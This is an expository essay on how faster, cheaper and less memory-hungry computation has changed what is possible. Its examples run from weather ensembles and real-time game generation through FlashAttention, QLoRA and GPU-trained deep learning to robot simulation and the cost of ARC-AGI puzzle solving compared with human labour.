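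The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and its American counterpart have run ensembles routinely since the early 1990s. In 2007 the European ensemble had 51 members, each with half the resolution of the main forecast and fewer vertical levels. By the rule above, each member took roughly a twelfth of the main forecast's computation, and the whole ensemble took about four times the main forecast's. Members can run at the same time on separate machines, but the time steps of a single forecast must run in order, so it is easier to buy a bigger ensemble than a faster forecast.

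Machine-learned weather models have made much larger ensembles practical. They learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they need far less computation per forecast than physics-based models do. *Huge Ensembles* (Mahesh et al., 2024) used one to produce 7,424 forecasts for each day of the summer of 2023. According to the paper, physics-based ensembles have up to 100 members, and ensembles of thousands are computationally infeasible with physics-based models.

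The gain from a larger ensemble is in forecasting rare events. If an event has a one in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day, a 51-member ensemble will contain no example of it 95% of the time. A 7,424-member ensemble should contain about seven, enough for a rough estimate of the odds. This only helps if the model gets the odds right, and past weather, which the model is trained on, contains few examples of the rarest events.

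Like the ENIAC runs, these were forecasts of past weather, so no deadline applied. A weather service could also run a physics-based ensemble of that size in time if it had about 150 times as many computers, because the members are independent, but that would cost too much. The machine-learned model is also an approximation, not a faster way of doing the same calculations. It learned from historical records that physics-based models had helped to reconstruct, so those models had to come first.

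### Worlds generated while someone plays

In interactive video at 24 frames a second, each frame must be ready in about 42 milliseconds. A film studio can spend hours on one frame because the audience watches later, but nobody can prepare a game's next frame in advance because it depends on what the player has just done.

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, a Google neural network that met deadlines of this kind. Trained on recordings of the 1993 shooter *Doom*, it generated each new frame from the previous frames and the player's key presses, with no game program running underneath. GameNGen is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Image generators of this type commonly take dozens of steps. On one of Google's AI chips, each step took 10 milliseconds, and turning the result into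 a picture took another 10.

The table shows how using fewer steps affected speed and quality. The last column gives, in decibels, how closely the frames match the real game, and higher is better.

| Denoising steps | Time per frame (milliseconds) | Frames per second | Match to the real game (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 650 | 1.5 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 32.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 31.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 25.5 |
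| 1, after distillation | 20 | 50 | 31.1 |

Cutting the number of steps from 64 to four made the system 13 times faster without reducing quality by this measure. Cutting it to one made the squared error about five times larger. Distillation, which trains a model to do in one step what the original does in several, recovered most of the lost quality. Valevski and colleagues chose four steps without distillation, which ran at 20 frames a second. In a test with clips of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds, human raters picked out the real game only 58% and 60% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

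The 64-step version could already produce the images, but at 1.5 frames a second, a player would wait more than half a second to see the effect of each key press, which makes *Doom* unplayable. Making it playable took little work, because most of the 64 steps turned out to be unnecessary.

Systems that generate many kinds of world gave up more quality to run in real time. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, announced in December 2024, turned a single image into a world that a player could explore, usually for 10 to 20 seconds. DeepMind's published examples came from a version too slow for live play, while a distilled version ran in real time at lower quality. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, ran live at 24 frames a second in higher resolution and kept its worlds consistent for a few minutes. To keep a place looking the same when the player returns a minute later, the model must use information from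 up to 1,440 frames back while meeting a 42-millisecond deadline for each new frame. DeepMind didn't say in its announcement how much of the gain came from fewer steps, a different design or more hardware, so Genie 3 is weaker evidence about speedups than GameNGen.

In January 2026 Google opened a version called Project Genie to some paying subscribers and limited each generated world to 60 seconds. The frame deadline was no longer the main obstacle for these users. A live world keeps hardware busy for as long as someone plays, so cost becomes a limit on session length.

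### Spoken conversation

Conversation also has a deadline, though a softer one, because a late reply is awkward rather than worthless. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o averaged 0.32 seconds, about 17 times faster than GPT-4. OpenAI described this delay as similar to a person's response time.

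ChatGPT's old voice mode could hold a conversation, but it paused before every answer because it chained together three models. One turned speech into text, a second wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. The second model never received the speaker's tone of voice and couldn't laugh or sing in its reply. GPT-4o handled sound directly in one model, which removed the chain's delays and let the model respond to tone.

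People who found the new version more natural may have been reacting to the speed, the tone or both. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by comparing GPT-4o with a version of itself that paused for five seconds before answering, or with a chain of three models fast enough to reply in a third of a second, but its announcement reports neither comparison.

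## What changes when a model fits in memory?

A slow program can still give an answer, but one that needs more memory than its machine has usually stops with an error and gives none. A job that needs 41 gigabytes on a 40-gigabyte chip fails as completely as one that needs 400, so memory looks like the sharpest limit on what a computer can do.

Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once and have their own memory. A high-end gaming GPU may have 24 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141. Intermediate results can overflow this memory even when the model fits easily.

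### A table with 4.3 billion entries

Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, use a step called attention, which compares every token with every other. The model computes three short lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values.

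Attention over N tokens produces N² scores. At 65,536 tokens that is about 4.3 billion scores, or 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. This is for one head of one layer, and a model runs many heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in each of many layers. The textbook procedure in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) keeps both the scores and the attention weights, which takes 17.2 gigabytes. If each token's value is a list of 64 numbers, all the values take only 8.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the memory the scores need.

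A program can compute exact attention without holding the whole table of weights in memory at once. Suppose a token gives raw weights of 1 and 3 to two other tokens, whose values are 10 and 20. The weighted average is (1 × 10 + 3 × 20) / (1 + 3) = 17.5. The program can keep running totals of the weighted values and the weights, which are 10 and 1 after the first token and 70 and 4 after the second, and divide at the end. It can discard each weight after adding it to the totals.

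*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) presents a practical method for computing attention with less memory. Training needs the attention weights a second time, when it works backwards through the calculation to find out how to adjust the model, so the program recomputes them instead of storing them. At 16,384 tokens, the extra memory for training one attention head fell from 2 gigabytes to 64 megabytes, and the training step ran about 35% slower. At 65,536 tokens, the standard program ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte chip, while the new one used 257 megabytes.

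Rabe and Staats thought the community had overlooked the trick, and later learned that other researchers had published the central algebra in 2019 for a different purpose. Meanwhile, many groups had designed approximate forms of attention, partly to avoid a table that exact attention does not need to store.

With the memory limit removed, running time became the constraint, because the program still compares every pair of tokens. One head took 45 seconds to run once on about a million tokens. At that rate, a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need almost two hours on one chip to process the text once.

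*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) made the memory-saving approach fast as well. It splits the table into blocks that fit in the small memory on the GPU's processors, which is about ten times faster than the GPU's main memory. This is the same idea as tiling in Leiserson's matrix program. In a test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard program, but it moved 4.4 gigabytes through main memory instead of 40.3 and ran in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

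The table below shows their measurements for one attention layer during training, with 16 sequences at a time on a GPU with 40 gigabytes.

| Tokens per sequence | Standard: memory | Standard: time | FlashAttention: memory | FlashAttention: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.2 GB | 3.7 ms | 0.2 GB | 2.3 ms |
| 4,096 | 17.0 GB | 50 ms | 0.8 GB | 30 ms |
| 16,384 | does not fit | – | 3.3 GB | 471 ms |
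| 65,536 | does not fit | – | 13.4 GB | 7,493 ms |

At 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention used a twentieth of the memory and ran 1.7 times as fast, or 3.3 times as fast with two options often used in training. Making the sequence four times as long takes four times the memory but 16 times as much time.

*AVO* (2026) calls storing the full table the naive method and treats a later version, FlashAttention-4, as the state of the art on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Matrix multiplication is twice as fast on those chips as on the previous generation, but other parts of the chip have improved less. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), exponentials and on-chip memory traffic now limit the speed of attention, so FlashAttention-4 replaces the chip's slow exponential unit with formulas that run on faster units.

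### Path-X

FlashAttention's best-known result is on Path-X, a test that no transformer had passed. Path-X is one of the long-input benchmarks in *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020). Each example is a 128 × 128 pixel image containing two circles and several dashed paths, and the model has to decide whether a path connects the circles. It receives the image as a row of 16,384 pixels, one token each, so it also has to learn which pixels are neighbours. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

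Tay and colleagues tried eleven models, most of them transformers with approximate attention, and none learned anything. On a version with 32 × 32 pixels, the same models scored between 67% and 77%.

With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, reaching 61.4% accuracy. A variant that skips most of the attention table reached 63.1% on images of 256 × 256 pixels, or 65,536 tokens. The paths in those images are shorter relative to the sequence, so a high score is easier to get.

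The memory saving did most to make the Path-X run practical. If memory keeps growing with the square of the sequence length, standard attention would need about 270 gigabytes per layer to process 16 Path-X images at a time, compared with 3.3 gigabytes for FlashAttention. The speedup was only two- to threefold, so a team with enough memory for the standard method could have got the same result by waiting two to three times as long. Speed probably also helped the score by shortening training. Dao and colleagues trained the model for a final 200 passes over the data, which added about four points, roughly a third of the model's margin over guessing.

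Memory wasn't the only obstacle, though. Several of the approximate models that failed in 2020 used about a gigabyte at 4,096 tokens, compared with 9.5 for the standard transformer, and their memory use grew slowly enough that 16,384 tokens should have fitted. Dao and colleagues also started with a model pretrained on 64 × 64 images, whereas Tay and colleagues had deliberately left such pretraining out of their benchmark. To isolate the effect of exact attention, someone would have to give the approximate models the same pretraining. Part of the problem also lay in the design of the models. Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, later raised transformers' scores on the benchmark by building in a preference for smooth patterns and nearby tokens, which took almost no extra computation.

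Speed played the larger part in Dao and colleagues' tests on text. With their method, a small GPT-2 trained on 4,096-token passages in 3.6 days, while Nvidia's well-tuned software took 4.7 days with 1,024-token passages. The model trained on longer passages also predicted text slightly better. On a task that matches European court cases to the human rights articles at issue, the score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384. These gains were gradual, unlike the jump from chance to 61% on Path-X.

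### Fine-tuning on one GPU

Sometimes the model itself is too big to fit in memory. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example to follow instructions or to write in the style of a law firm. Its memory use depends mainly on the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 12 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and eight for two running averages that steady the adjustments. Fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters therefore takes about 780 gigabytes, or ten data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

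*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) brought this memory requirement below 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU. It uses an existing technique, LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of added ones, commonly about 0.2% as many. This removes nearly all of the gradients and running averages, leaving about 130 gigabytes. QLoRA then stores each frozen parameter in four bits instead of 16, which brings the total to about 33 gigabytes plus some overhead. It converts parameters back to 16 bits when it uses them in a calculation.

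The drop from 780 to 48 gigabytes therefore combines an older sixfold saving with a new one of up to fourfold. In *FinLoRA* (2024), using LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, took 30.9 gigabytes at 16 bits and 8.3 gigabytes at four bits, a 3.7-fold saving that is consistent with this split.

Dettmers and colleagues trained their 65-billion-parameter chatbot on one professional GPU in 24 hours, and a smaller version on one consumer GPU in under 12 hours. With GPT-4 as the judge, the larger chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance, although the researchers concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time weren't trustworthy. They found no loss in performance from the four-bit format, but their comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning mostly used much smaller models.

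QLoRA let students and small companies with a single GPU adapt the largest publicly released models, whereas the speedups in earlier examples let more people use a system. By 2025 this was routine enough that a survey, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models*, listed the requirements as 48 gigabytes, "a well-chosen small dataset, and patience".

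### Trading memory for time

A program can also save memory by taking more time. Training normally stores the output of every layer until the backward pass needs it. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that stores only some of these outputs and recomputes the rest. In a network with 100 layers, for example, a program can keep every tenth output and recompute the others ten at a time, so it holds about 20 outputs instead of 100. This requires one extra forward pass, which makes a training step about a third longer. For an image network with 1,000 layers, the method cut memory from 48 gigabytes to 7.

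With recomputation, a researcher could probably have trained a model even on Path-X using standard attention, one image at a time. Extrapolation from Dao and colleagues' measurements suggests that standard attention needs about 17 gigabytes per layer for a single image, and with recomputation a 40-gigabyte GPU would have to hold only one such layer at a time. Based on the speeds above, training would have taken perhaps two to five times as long.

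Offloading keeps the model in the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than GPU memory, and sends each layer to the GPU when needed. According to *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training* (2025), developers use it widely where resources are limited, but it slows training. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced the delay by fetching the next layer while the GPU works on the current one. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on one H200 in a machine with 1.5 terabytes of main memory. The model barely fits, since it needs 1.44 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter. Holding all of that in GPU memory would take 11 H200s.

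MegaTrain also trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens a second on a 24-gigabyte gaming GPU, where an established offloading program ran out of memory. At that speed, a fine-tuning set of ten million tokens takes about eight hours, but a trillion tokens, less than developers now use to train a large model from scratch, would take 93 years. Fitting the model in memory therefore makes fine-tuning practical on this GPU, but not training from scratch.

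The same pattern holds for long inputs. Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 512,000 tokens using one GPU. Each step took 871 seconds, so a thousand steps would take about ten days.

The memory limit moves to main memory, which *Horizon-LM* (2026) calls the true feasibility boundary for training on one machine. Yuan and colleagues suggest going further and using solid-state drives, which cost about ten cents a gigabyte compared with about $20 for GPU memory. But at 10 gigabytes a second, reading the two terabytes of parameters in a trillion-parameter model takes more than three minutes, and each training step has to read them at least twice.

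Someone in a hurry can split the model across several GPUs instead. If the work divided perfectly, ten GPUs would finish in a tenth of the time for the same rental cost. In practice, the GPUs also spend time exchanging data, and the user has to be able to get ten of them. Yuan and colleagues cite a survey of 167 American universities in which only two averaged more than one H100, an earlier Nvidia data-centre GPU, per student.

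A memory threshold is therefore often a time or money threshold. A buyer with a spare week or a larger budget can cross it without any new method, so in the threshold model, a memory saving reduces the time or money needed for a computation that was already possible. The exception is a computation with a tight deadline. The link between main memory and an H200 carries at most 128 gigabytes a second, or about 5 gigabytes in the 42 milliseconds a game has for each frame. A world-generating model with more than 5 gigabytes of parameters can't stream them all from main memory for every frame, so they have to be in GPU memory before play starts.

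## Did faster training make deep learning work?

Researchers, too, will wait only so long to find out whether an idea works. Hardly anyone starts a training run that will take a year, and nobody starts twenty of them in a row to find the best settings. This matters because new methods rarely work on the first attempt.

Suppose a researcher gives an idea one year, and each version she tries has a one in ten chance of working. If a training run takes a year, she gets one try. If runs are 20 times faster, each takes about 18 days and she gets 20 tries, so her chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the tries are independent. In practice she learns from each failure, which improves her odds, but if the idea is hopeless, all 20 versions fail.

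Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the best-known example. Its central algorithm, backpropagation, dates from the 1970s and 1980s, but the results that convinced most of the field came between 2010 and 2012, soon after researchers began training on GPUs.

### From weeks to hours

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a gaming GPU, the GTX 280, with a dual-core processor running well-tuned code. The GPU trained the smallest fully connected network 13 times as fast and the largest, which had 45 million parameters, 73 times as fast. Training the largest network on 20 million examples would have taken 29 days on the processor and less than ten hours on the GPU. Comparable networks in then-recent papers had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, partly because training took so long.

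Much of the engineering went into avoiding delays outside the arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows took about 20 milliseconds, but the GPU spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. The rest was spent copying numbers between main memory and the GPU, so by Amdahl's law a faster GPU would have saved almost no time. Raina and colleagues kept the network's parameters in GPU memory throughout and copied the training examples to it in large batches.

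They measured speed, not accuracy, so their tests don't show that bigger networks were better. They argued by analogy that bigger networks would be better, because simple models trained on far more text had beaten sophisticated ones in some language tasks.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) measured accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Many researchers thought plain deep networks were hard to train because the signal that tells each layer how to change fades as it passes back through the layers. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks really failed or just needed more training time. This was hard to check on ordinary computers, where a single run could take weeks or months.

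Training ran about 40 times as fast on a GTX 280. The best network had 12 million parameters and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier methods, which were more complicated. Training took 114.5 hours, or nearly five days. Without the speedup, it would have taken about six months.

The trend across network sizes is better evidence than a difference of four digits, which could be luck. In four networks of similar design, the error fell from 0.49% to 0.35% as the number of parameters rose from 1.3 million to 12 million. Even the smallest of the four would have taken 39 days to train on an ordinary processor.

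Researchers could have shown without a GPU that plain deep networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits. Cireşan and colleagues got theirs below 1% error in under two hours on a GPU, which is equivalent to about three days on a CPU. That result would probably not have changed many minds, because a network with a single hidden layer had reached 0.70% in 2003. The GPU made it practical to keep training until the deep networks outperformed every other method. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, then combined several networks and reached 0.31%, which required several long training runs instead of one.

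### Nine months for one network

MNIST is an easy test. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its annual contest asked programs to sort them into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network that won in 2012, now called AlexNet. An answer counted as wrong if the right label wasn't among a program's five best guesses. The winning entry, which averaged seven networks, had an error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. That gap is very large whether or not it broke the longer trend. A single network had an error of 18.2%.

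Krizhevsky and colleagues trained one network in five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. They didn't measure how long it would have taken on ordinary processors, but the earlier speedups of 40 and 73 times make 50 a reasonable guess. Training would then have taken 250 to 300 days. A server with many processor cores would have narrowed the gap.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained many versions of their network. They removed layers one at a time, switched off a normalisation step, changed how the network summarised neighbouring features and compared a version with half as many filters. Ten full runs would take about two months on their hardware. At a fiftieth of the speed, one run would take nine months and ten would take seven and a half years.

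Faced with that, they would probably have trained a smaller network. They wrote that its size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by the training time they were "willing to tolerate". The version with half as many filters had an error 1.2 percentage points higher. A fiftyfold cut in computation is between five and six halvings, so if each halving added 1.2 points, a single network's error would have been about 25%, barely below the runner-up's. This estimate is crude, and each halving probably adds more error as the network shrinks, but it suggests that most of AlexNet's lead depended on fast training.

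### Data and better methods

Most of the lead also depended on things other than training speed, including the amount of data. A network with 60 million parameters can memorise a small set of images instead of learning what the images in each category have in common. Until shortly before the contest, labelled image collections typically held tens of thousands of pictures, but the contest provided 1.2 million. Even that wasn't enough, so Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on shifted and mirrored crops of each picture. Without these, they wrote, they would have had to use much smaller networks.

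Another remedy, dropout, randomly switches off half the units in a layer at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. It roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so part of the GPU's speed went to running a slower method that gave better results.

Some of the speed came from the network's design. Krizhevsky and colleagues used rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In a test on a smaller network, these units reached a given training error six times faster than the older kind. If the same factor held for AlexNet, training it with the older units would have taken about a month instead of under a week. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

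The timing is also a reason not to give GPUs all the credit. According to Cireşan and colleagues, programmers ran convolutional networks (AlexNet's type) on GPUs in 2005 with modest speedups, and by 2009 some ran about a hundred times as fast as on a CPU. Fast training therefore existed before the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010 and made the value of that speed obvious.

Dividing the credit among the ingredients isn't very meaningful, because each would have helped much less without the others. Even with a GPU, a network of this size would have overfitted badly on only a few thousand pictures per experiment. One training run on 1.2 million pictures would have taken most of a year without a GPU.

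### A thousand machines or three

Someone without a GPU could have waited for ordinary processors to catch up. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grows 100 to 1,000 times per decade. At those rates, a 50-fold gain takes roughly six to eight and a half years.

The quicker alternative was to use many processors at once. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion parameters on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. They used 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos to see whether the network would learn to recognise common objects by itself. After three days, one of its units could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always guessing "not a face".

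One of those machines would have needed more than eight years to do the same work. Le and colleagues conjectured that long training times had helped to prevent earlier results of this kind, because researchers usually shrank their networks and datasets to keep training times practical.

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated much of the experiment on three machines with four gaming GPUs each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Their work comes closest to a controlled test of the objection that enough compute would have delivered the same capability anyway.

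| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues, smaller network | Coates and colleagues, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Accuracy of the best face detector | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The objection is partly right, because Le and colleagues got their result first, without GPUs, by using far more hardware. But Coates and colleagues thought such a cluster was probably beyond the reach of most deep learning researchers, whereas a university laboratory could buy the three machines the GPU version needed. The GPU version let more researchers run the experiment, and run it more often.

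Each GPU in the smaller run did the work of about 1,300 processor cores, compared with at most about 145 in the 2009 tests. Newer GPUs explain some of the difference, and the large cluster probably also lost a lot of time passing data between machines. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million parameters over an ordinary office network takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU needs only milliseconds per image to compute updates to them. They bought much faster network links, which can move the same data in about a seventh of a second.

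They also rearranged the network slightly so that groups of units took input from the same patch of the image. The GPU could then do most of the work as ordinary matrix multiplication, and the program's speed rose from about 300 billion operations a second to between 700 and 900 billion.

With 16 machines, Coates and colleagues trained a network more than six times as large as the largest published before it. Its best detectors for faces, upper bodies and cats were all less accurate than those in the smaller network, and they concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. This was a useful finding for three days of training, but it would have been disappointing if it had required a thousand-machine cluster.

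The test isn't perfectly controlled. The two teams shared a senior researcher, Andrew Ng, and Coates and colleagues thanked Le for helping them reproduce his results. They also knew in advance that the experiment would work, which removed most of the risk of a long run. Their network was larger than the original, and they trained it one stage at a time.

The choice of method also mattered, since in 2012 at least one team appears to have had enough compute for a result like AlexNet's but was pursuing a different idea. AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days to train, and the smaller network of Coates and colleagues took about 24. If the conversion between GPUs and processors carries over, Le and colleagues' cluster could have trained an AlexNet in a day or two without any GPUs. They used it mainly to learn from unlabelled pictures. When they adapted their network to name objects, it was right 15.8%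 of the time across about 20,000 ImageNet categories, while a version of AlexNet was right 32.6% of the time across about 10,000. The second task is easier, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

### Robots that practise in simulation

Robots that learn by trial and error need a lot of practice. A real robot can only practise in real time and can break when it falls, so researchers mostly train the controller in simulation and then move it to the real robot.

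*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes one of the largest efforts of this kind, in which OpenAI's simulated hands practised for a total of about 13,000 simulated years. This took several months on 64 data-centre GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Even if training had taken a full year, the simulated hands would have practised about 13,000 times as fast as one real hand working without a break. No laboratory could do that much practice on real hands, so the simulator made it possible, not just cheaper.

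A simulator is an approximation, so a controller that works in it may fail on a real hand. OpenAI therefore varied the simulated friction, gravity, object sizes and many other details, and automatically widened the variation whenever the controller did well. OpenAI expected that a controller able to adapt to thousands of slightly different simulations would also adapt to the real world. The variation made training harder and increased the amount of practice needed.

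Runs this long changed how the team worked. Starting over with a different network design would have thrown away weeks or months of training, which the team considered too expensive. They rarely trained from scratch and instead kept improving the same controller while they changed the simulator and the settings around it. When they wanted a new design, they trained the new network to copy the old one's actions, which preserved most of the skill. Researchers can therefore work around slow experiments, but they still start over less often. A bad early choice is also harder to detect if nobody trains a second controller without it.

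Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to walk using one workstation GPU. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for slopes, stairs and obstacles. Earlier projects on rough ground had reported 12 hours for robots that couldn't sense the terrain and 82 to 120 hours for robots that could. ANYmal sensed the terrain, so 20 minutes was about 360 times faster than the slowest earlier result of 120 hours, although the tasks and methods weren't identical. The team then tested the trained controllers on the real robot.

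Most of the gain came from running the simulation on the GPU. Older simulators ran on CPUs and sent their results to a GPU for learning, and this copying could take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's computation. Rudin and colleagues ran both the simulation and the learning on the GPU, with thousands of simulated robots at once.

Adding more robots stopped helping after a point. Each controller update uses a fixed amount of experience, so with more robots, each one contributes a shorter stretch of walking. Training worked poorly when that stretch was shorter than about 25 consecutive simulation steps, or half a second, because the learning method couldn't connect an action with its later consequences. The largest batches of experience produced the best controllers but took longer, so some of the speed came from accepting slightly worse controllers.

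Short runs matter most for tuning, where a researcher repeats the training with different settings. Twenty consecutive runs take 100 days at 120 hours each, but under seven hours at 20 minutes each. Rudin and colleagues suggest that short runs could make tuning automatic, or let someone train a robot for a particular building from a scan of it.

People soon become the bottleneck. If a researcher needs an hour to study each result and decide what to change, making training 360 times as fast shortens the whole cycle from 121 hours to 80 minutes, which is only about 90 times as fast. Tests on the real robot slow the cycle further.

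Walking is also much easier to learn than handling a cube. The batch sizes that Rudin and colleagues compared amount to 17 to 68 days of simulated walking per controller, roughly 70,000 to 280,000 times less than OpenAI's hand needed. Even at the faster end of that range, one workstation GPU would take more than two and a half years to simulate the hand's 13,000 years of practice, assuming that simulating a hand turning a cube takes as little computation as simulating a walking robot.

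## What changes when an answer costs less than it is worth?

Money usually limits what a buyer can spend on an answer, whereas a researcher running an experiment is limited mostly by time. A buyer won't pay more for an answer than it is worth to them, or more than the cheapest alternative costs. For a lot of office work, the alternative is having a person do it, as it was for the shop owner.

Even if an AI system can do a job, people have little reason to use it until it costs less than human labour, unless workers are scarce or slow. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, is an unusually well-documented case of an AI system becoming cheaper than people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, has published what many of the scores cost and has also paid people to solve the puzzles.

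### Puzzles that people find easy

The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few small grids of coloured squares, usually about three, and the grid that each turns into. The solver must work out the rule and draw the right result for a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to pick out a coloured checkerboard from a grey background. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain that every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The solver gets two tries, and a grid with any wrong square scores nothing.

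Two people who tried a private set of the puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average paid online worker solved 77% of a public set. Language models did far worse for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test an unreleased model, o3-preview, on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model solved 75.7% of them with six runs per puzzle, at an estimated $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 runs per puzzle, it used 172 times as much compute and solved 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle.

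ARC Prize's public leaderboard accepted only systems that cost less than $10,000 to test. Testing the model cost $2,680 in its cheaper setting and $456,000 in the other, so only the cheaper setting qualified. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so the model cost about five times as much as a person in the cheaper setting and about 900 times as much in the other. ARC Prize wrote that this wasn't economical yet, but expected it to compete with human work fairly soon.

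Customers couldn't buy this performance at first. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it would not offer the preview's level of compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few to rank. Cost only partly explains the lower scores, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles and hadn't trained the released model on them directly.

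### Crossing the human price

Prices fell quickly over the next 14 months. GPT-5 solved 65.7% for 51 cents a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% for 49 cents, according to a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). In December 2025, ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 and called this an efficiency gain of about 390 times in one year (quoted in Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*).

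Even so, GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much as a person. Vahdati and colleagues list two models from early 2026. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored over 96% for $7.17, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88. Soon afterwards Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for 52 cents, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Multiple of the $5 human price |
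|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 runs | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | 5.2 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 runs | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | early 2026 | over 96% | $7.17 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 0.38 |
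| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 | 0.10 |

The price of scoring about 75%, close to the average paid worker's score, fell below $5 per puzzle by November 2025 at the latest. The price of scoring above 90% fell below $5 in early 2026, and the price of scoring in the high eighties may have done so in December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists a score of 86.2% for the ordinary version of GPT-5.2, whose tokens cost a twelfth as much as the Pro version's. If the ordinary version wrote as many tokens as Pro, each puzzle cost about a dollar.

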